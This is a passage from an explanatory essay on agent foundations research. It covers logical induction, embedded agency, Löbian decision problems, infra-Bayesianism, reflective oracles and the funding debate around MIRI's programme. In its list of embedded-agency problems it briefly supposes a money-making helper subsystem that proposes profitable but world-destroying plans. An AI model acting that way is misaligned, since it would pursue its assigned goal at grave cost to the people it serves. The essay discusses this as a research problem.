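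The last step is to find prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. Suppose we raise the price of each sentence the pool wants to buy and lower the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Traders must respond continuously to prices, without jumping from buying to selling, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The computer tries fractions as prices until it finds some close enough to these that the pool can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so its total gain stays below $1.

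### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many theorems from the criterion alone, mostly by describing a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, with a price of 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one.

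These two results are weaker than they look, because a reasoner that gave every sentence probability 0 and changed it to 1 when a proof arrived would also end up certain of every theorem. The more impressive results concern the probabilities a logical inductor assigns before proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each input n, the claim that the output is one of those three numbers is easy to write down and very slow to check. The probability that a logical inductor gives the nth claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who might begin to trust Ramanujan's new unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

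The same holds for relationships between statements. If exactly one of several statements about the program must be true, their probabilities come to add up to 1 before anyone can tell which one is true. If no efficient method can pick out a group of distant digits of pi in which 7 is more or less common than one in ten, the probability that a distant digit is a 7 approaches 10%. Otherwise, a trader could profit on average by repeatedly buying underpriced shares or selling overpriced ones. Both properties that MIRI had struggled to combine therefore follow from one criterion.

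Logical induction also helps with statements about infinitely many things, where a robot that treated all proportions of black ravens as equally likely had trouble. If a computer can list infinitely many sentences that are together consistent with the axioms, the limiting prices give a positive probability to all of them being true. The limit also predicts any string of bits at least as well as Solomonoff's prior does, apart from a constant factor. But a universal statement that is true but unprovable never reaches probability 1, even though each of its instances does. No computable method with a coherent limit can avoid this in every case.

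### Where it falls short of the robot

On any particular day, a logical inductor may violate most of Jaynes's desiderata. It represents plausibilities by real numbers, as (I) requires, but it might give ψ a probability of 0.01 and "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12, contrary to the common sense that (II) requires. The probability of φ given ψ would then be 1,200%, except that the definition caps it at 100%. The inductor may also give different probabilities to φ and "not not φ", so two ways of reasoning to the same conclusion can give different results, contrary to (IIIa). The algorithm's probabilities also depend on the order in which it lists the traders, so relabelling a problem might change them, contrary to (IIIc).

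A given day's prices are also not guaranteed to use all the evidence, as (IIIb) requires. We could set every price on day 23 to zero and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from one bad day. The theorems are about the long run and imply nothing about how good the answer to a particular question will be on a particular day.

A logical inductor also revises its probabilities in a way that the robot cannot. The robot learns by conditioning, but a coherent reasoner already gives every theorem probability 1, so conditioning on a newly proved theorem changes nothing. A logical inductor's prices change because the deductive process publishes more theorems, new traders join the pool and old ones have more time to compute. The algorithm then solves for a new set of prices instead of deriving them from the previous day's by Bayes's rule. Conditioning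 is still useful for adding an axiom, since conditioning every day's prices on it gives a logical inductor for the extended theory.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal comparable to Solomonoff's. They also prove that no computable formula can tell us, for every theorem, from what day a logical inductor's probability for it will stay above 99%, 99.9%, and so on. With such a formula, we could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the sentence's probability was lower than the formula allows for a theorem. One search or the other would always succeed. But no algorithm can decide provability in general, however fast the computer that runs it, so no such formula can exist.

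The algorithm also cannot concentrate on a question that matters. Corfield thought this left out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, the hunches and analogies that lead mathematicians to take a conjecture seriously. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied under Yuan's post that a logical inductor will learn from an analogy if an efficient program can write it as two lists of statements that tend to be true or false together. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many analogies take this form in practice.

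Given unlimited time, a logical inductor's beliefs become coherent, so the robot's rules correctly describe where good reasoning ends up. A defender of Jaynes can therefore use the rules as an ideal to approximate. But a reasoner that waits for every proof also becomes certain of every theorem in the limit, and it is useless in the meantime. A logical inductor is better because it notices patterns earlier. That requires the betting criterion, which is not among Jaynes's desiderata, although it is a weakened form of the Dutch book argument and so comes from the same Bayesian tradition.

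### Heuristic estimates and decisions

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, tried to fill some of these gaps by proposing to study "heuristic estimators". These would take a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments about it, and return a best guess that further arguments could revise. The researchers start by presuming that two quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

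For example, a number chosen at random near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. If we presume independence, the chance that the number and the number two above it are both prime is about 1 in 53,000. But if one is odd, so is the other, and taking this into account doubles the estimate. Revising an estimate this way is closer to how mathematicians guess than a market of traders is, and it focuses on the question at hand. But Christiano and his colleagues had no estimator that met all their conditions, and they left finding one as an open problem.

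Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices in 2023, with a theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which consists of a recommended option and an estimate of its reward. The agent must keep testing efficiently computable hypotheses whose estimates are higher than the reward it expects, and it stops relying on those that repeatedly overestimate. For example, if the digits of pi look random to the agent, it learns to assign a value of about 10 cents to a ticket that pays $1 if a distant digit is a 7. As with logical induction, the guarantees apply only in the long run. The theory also covers games in which other players try to predict what the agent will do, so the agent can't treat its own reasoning as separate from the world it reasons about.

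## Reasoning from inside the world: embedded agency

Even if a machine could compute every consequence of its beliefs without using time or memory, the robot's rules might still not suit it. Jaynes's robot reasons about urns and burglars from outside, while a real machine is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), then researchers at MIRI, explain this difference in *Embedded Agency* with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. The material first appeared as illustrated posts in 2018.

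Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is in the same position. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no controller, and her head is smaller than the world it would have to model. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can alter herself, and other things can alter her.

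Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's problems into four overlapping areas:

- **Decision theory:** what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models:** how to model a world that is larger than the modeller and contains it.
- **Robust delegation:** how to trust a successor, or one's own future self, that is more capable than oneself.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how to keep an agent's parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world might create a helper to make money, and the helper might propose profitable plans that would destroy the world.

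Decision theory and world-models bear most directly on what Jaynes took for granted.

### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian reasoner learns by shifting belief among the hypotheses it started with. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the reasoner's only hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 60% and that it is 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for either side is ordinary. If heads lead by 100, the odds are 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17 to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis. As the tosses continue, the lead will keep reversing, and the reasoner will alternate between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, without ever converging.

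The reasoner has applied the rules correctly, and if it began with equal weights, its total logarithmic score is guaranteed never to fall more than 1 bit below that of the better hypothesis. But each hypothesis scores, on average, about 0.03 bits per toss less than a constant prediction of 50% would, so the total shortfall keeps growing. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, a reasoner's estimates of averages and hidden quantities may also be bad. AIXI's predictions have a similar guarantee relative to any computable predictor, but the known results about how well it acts all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

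Someone using Jaynes's robot could just add 50% to the list. This doesn't work for Emmy, because a complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, and that won't fit in her head.

The argument from size has a gap, though. Demski and Garrabrant grant that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, which may take up little room, and lack only the ability to work out what follows. If Emmy could deduce everything that follows from what she knows, the truth might fit on her list after all. But she could then also work out what she was about to believe and do, which causes other problems.

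### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows.

The same thing can happen with a probability. Let S be the sentence "the robot gives S a probability below 1/2". Once the robot has chosen a number, S is either true or false, as Jaynes requires. Suppose the robot knows its own beliefs and gives S a probability of 0.3. Then S is true, and the robot can see this, so it should raise the probability to 1. But then S is false, and the probability should drop to 0, which makes S true again. A probability of exactly 1/2 doesn't work either, because S is then false.

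A logical inductor handles a dated version of this sentence. For each day n, let S(n) be the sentence "the price of S(n) on day n is below 1/2". The deductive process can settle S(n) once the market has set that day's prices. If the price stayed at 40 cents, a trader could keep buying shares that later turned out to be worth $1. If it stayed at 60 cents, a trader could keep selling shares that turned out to be worthless. Either trader would gain without limit, so the price must approach 50 cents as n grows, as Garrabrant and his colleagues prove in "Logical Induction".

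A trader would also profit by buying whenever the price is slightly below 50 cents and selling whenever it is slightly above, but traders must respond continuously to prices, so they can't switch this suddenly. The inductor therefore remains uncertain about a sentence that it could settle by reading its own price to enough decimal places. It avoids the paradox because it doesn't know its current beliefs exactly.

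### The choice between $5 and $10

An agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill should take the $10. To compare the options, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one. Under the robot's rules, the probability of an outcome B given an action A is p(AB)/p(A). If the agent has deduced that it will not do A, this ratio is 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that relies on logical proof can do even worse. Their agent is a program that chooses between $5 and $10 and has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever amount it takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes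 the $5.

To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

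Everything the agent proved is true, so thinking longer will not correct the agent. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. An agent that checks shorter proofs first and acts on the first informative one would take the $10 here. But the absurd proof can be the shortest if we replace the world with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse.

Making the agent unsure of its own actions does not reliably help. Suppose it is confident that it will turn left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly because its circuits would be damaged, and it turns left for that reason alone. Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then often works, but random trials may not reveal the consequences of a policy. For example, a rare, unpredictable theft by a security guard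 may have different consequences from a policy of stealing, especially if the employer can read the guard's source code before hiring.

An agent that others can predict may also do better by not acting on what it knows. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he infers that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells Alice to do what she would have committed to before seeing the card. This requires her earlier self to have foreseen every situation, which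 an agent smaller than its world may be unable to do.

Delegation is difficult too. Someone visiting a new city plans a route but not every step, and trusts their later self to work out the rest. The classical theory can't account for this kind of trust, because a logically omniscient agent that knows its later self will be rational already knows exactly what that self will do. And by Löb's theorem, an agent that trusts its successor because it trusts whatever its own reasoning can prove ends up with inconsistent beliefs.

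People choose the $10 without trouble, but Demski and Garrabrant's example shows that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how people do it. The example is not a prediction that future machines will struggle with such choices.

### Repairing the ideal

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano devised reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with agents that model one another. If two agents each simulate the other, neither simulation ever finishes. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that themselves consult it, and it answers at random where a fixed answer would produce a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine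 outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is acceptable when the probability is exactly 50%.

Bayesian agents with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses, so realizability can hold even in a world with many other reasoners. This approach keeps nearly all of the robot's design, including a single prior and learning by conditioning. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agents need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

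Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, replaces exact hypotheses with ones that can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. As Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP, an agent can use only hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, so an ordinary Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the whole world is that simple. If the world is an endless string of bits, for example, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can require every even-numbered bit to be 0 and allow any pattern in the others, even one no computer could generate. Formally, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent has a prior over these sets.

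The agent could use the hypothesis that the coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, which includes the truth. It judges each option by the worst case in the set. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is then worth 40 cents to the agent, and so is one that pays $1 on tails, although the pair is worth exactly $1. Using a range abandons Jaynes's first condition, that a single real number represents each plausibility. The agent still needs one of its sets to contain the truth, but that is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability. The drawback is that an agent that plans for the worst may turn down good bets.

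Kosoy also applies the theory to Newcomb's problem. A predictor lets a player take either a closed box alone or that box and another containing $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. An agent cannot fully model something that is predicting it, so Kosoy treats this as another case in which the true world is not among the agent's exact hypotheses. She says infra-Bayesianism solves a very large class of such problems.

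The theory has since moved towards learning algorithms. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied a gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines and knows their behaviour only as sets of distributions. In one case, the gambler's total shortfall over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computing such learning requires.

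In the 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism*, which builds on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's work, Demski kept probabilities but dropped strict conditioning. Jaynes's robot learns by accepting some statement as certain. But suppose a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight raises someone's confidence that it is green from 30% to 70%. They may be unable to name any fact they are now certain of. Jeffrey's rule updates their other beliefs to reflect this change. If a green cloth has an 80% chance of selling and any other a 40% chance, the chance of a sale is now 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%.

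Demski allows still freer changes in belief, including those that come from thinking longer, as long as the agent cannot predict their direction. If it expects its probability for a statement to average 70% tomorrow, it should assign 70% today. A logical inductor, which revises its prices without conditioning, approaches this standard in the long run. Demski's approach assumes much less than the robot's rules do but, unlike them, doesn't determine what an agent should believe after a given experience.

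*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Google that included Hutter, is the most ambitious attempt to save conditioning. It describes Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis is a whole "universe" that contains the agent, so the agent's actions are evidence about the world, and in particular about other agents that resemble it.

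This changes how the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In classical game theory, each player should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the agent is 90% sure that its copy will choose as it does, it expects 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 from cooperating and 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.40 from defecting, so it cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world. Philosophers dispute it, and Kosoy thinks it fails in some other problems with predictors.

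Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among the hypotheses. They use reflective oracles to construct a class of hypotheses that meets this condition and includes every computable universe. The robot can therefore be part of the world and keep its rules, but nobody could build such a robot.

### The dispute over usefulness

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's theoretical work in 2016, with help from four technical advisers and eight academics. It considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with the alternatives. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

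Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives some of the reasons. One adviser expected real agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it helps, and doubted that Löb's theorem would be a problem for them. Another objected that a guarantee about what a system eventually believes reveals little about one that reasons briefly and then acts. This adviser thought a system that misses patterns could be perfectly safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately, and preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects an existing learning algorithm's known tendency to be overconfident.

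Replying for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) argued that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate something that wouldn't work. He traced the disagreement to two of his beliefs, that advanced AI would be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. The first belief is unresolved, but the second has held up poorly, since the leading systems still come from deep learning.

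A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The funder remained sceptical overall but thought there was now a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable.

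A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, one of the original 2018 posts, made a more philosophical objection. Ideals such as Solomonoff induction combine all practical strategies, with more weight on the better ones, and a real agent is just one of those strategies. To the commenter, saying that the agent "approximates" the ideal was like saying that a strong chess player approximates a rule of consulting every possible player. Another reader replied that chess programs do well with a shortened version of the ideal search. The commenter answered that many different shortcuts lead to the same ideal, so the ideal can't explain why one works better than another. This is a good argument against treating the robot as a design guide, but it doesn't affect the robot's use as a standard for judging real agents.

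MIRI eventually gave up on the programme. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become its top priority, because it doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. That June, MIRI (2024) parted with its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant. It praised the team's work but said that Yudkowsky and Soares increasingly doubted such research would yield significant results soon enough. Demski lost his job too. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he said he would continue the research, focusing on when one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

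Language models have strengthened the objection in one respect, because a single network both represents the world and chooses the output, leaving no separate decision procedure to compare with a theory. They also lack the guarantees that the robot gets from realizability. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems*, an essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, observes that a model looks like Alexei within one conversation, where text goes in and text comes out. Over a longer period it looks more like Emmy, because its answers influence people whose conversations may help train its successors. The essay attributes the unreliability of language models partly to their lack of any formal framework for decisions. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how to fix the problem.

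Meulemans and colleagues suggest their ideal agents as a theoretical model of today's systems, because a language model that acts as an agent has also learned to predict both what it will see and what it will do. However, their convergence results apply only to agents whose hypotheses include the true universe, and nobody has shown that a trained network meets that condition.
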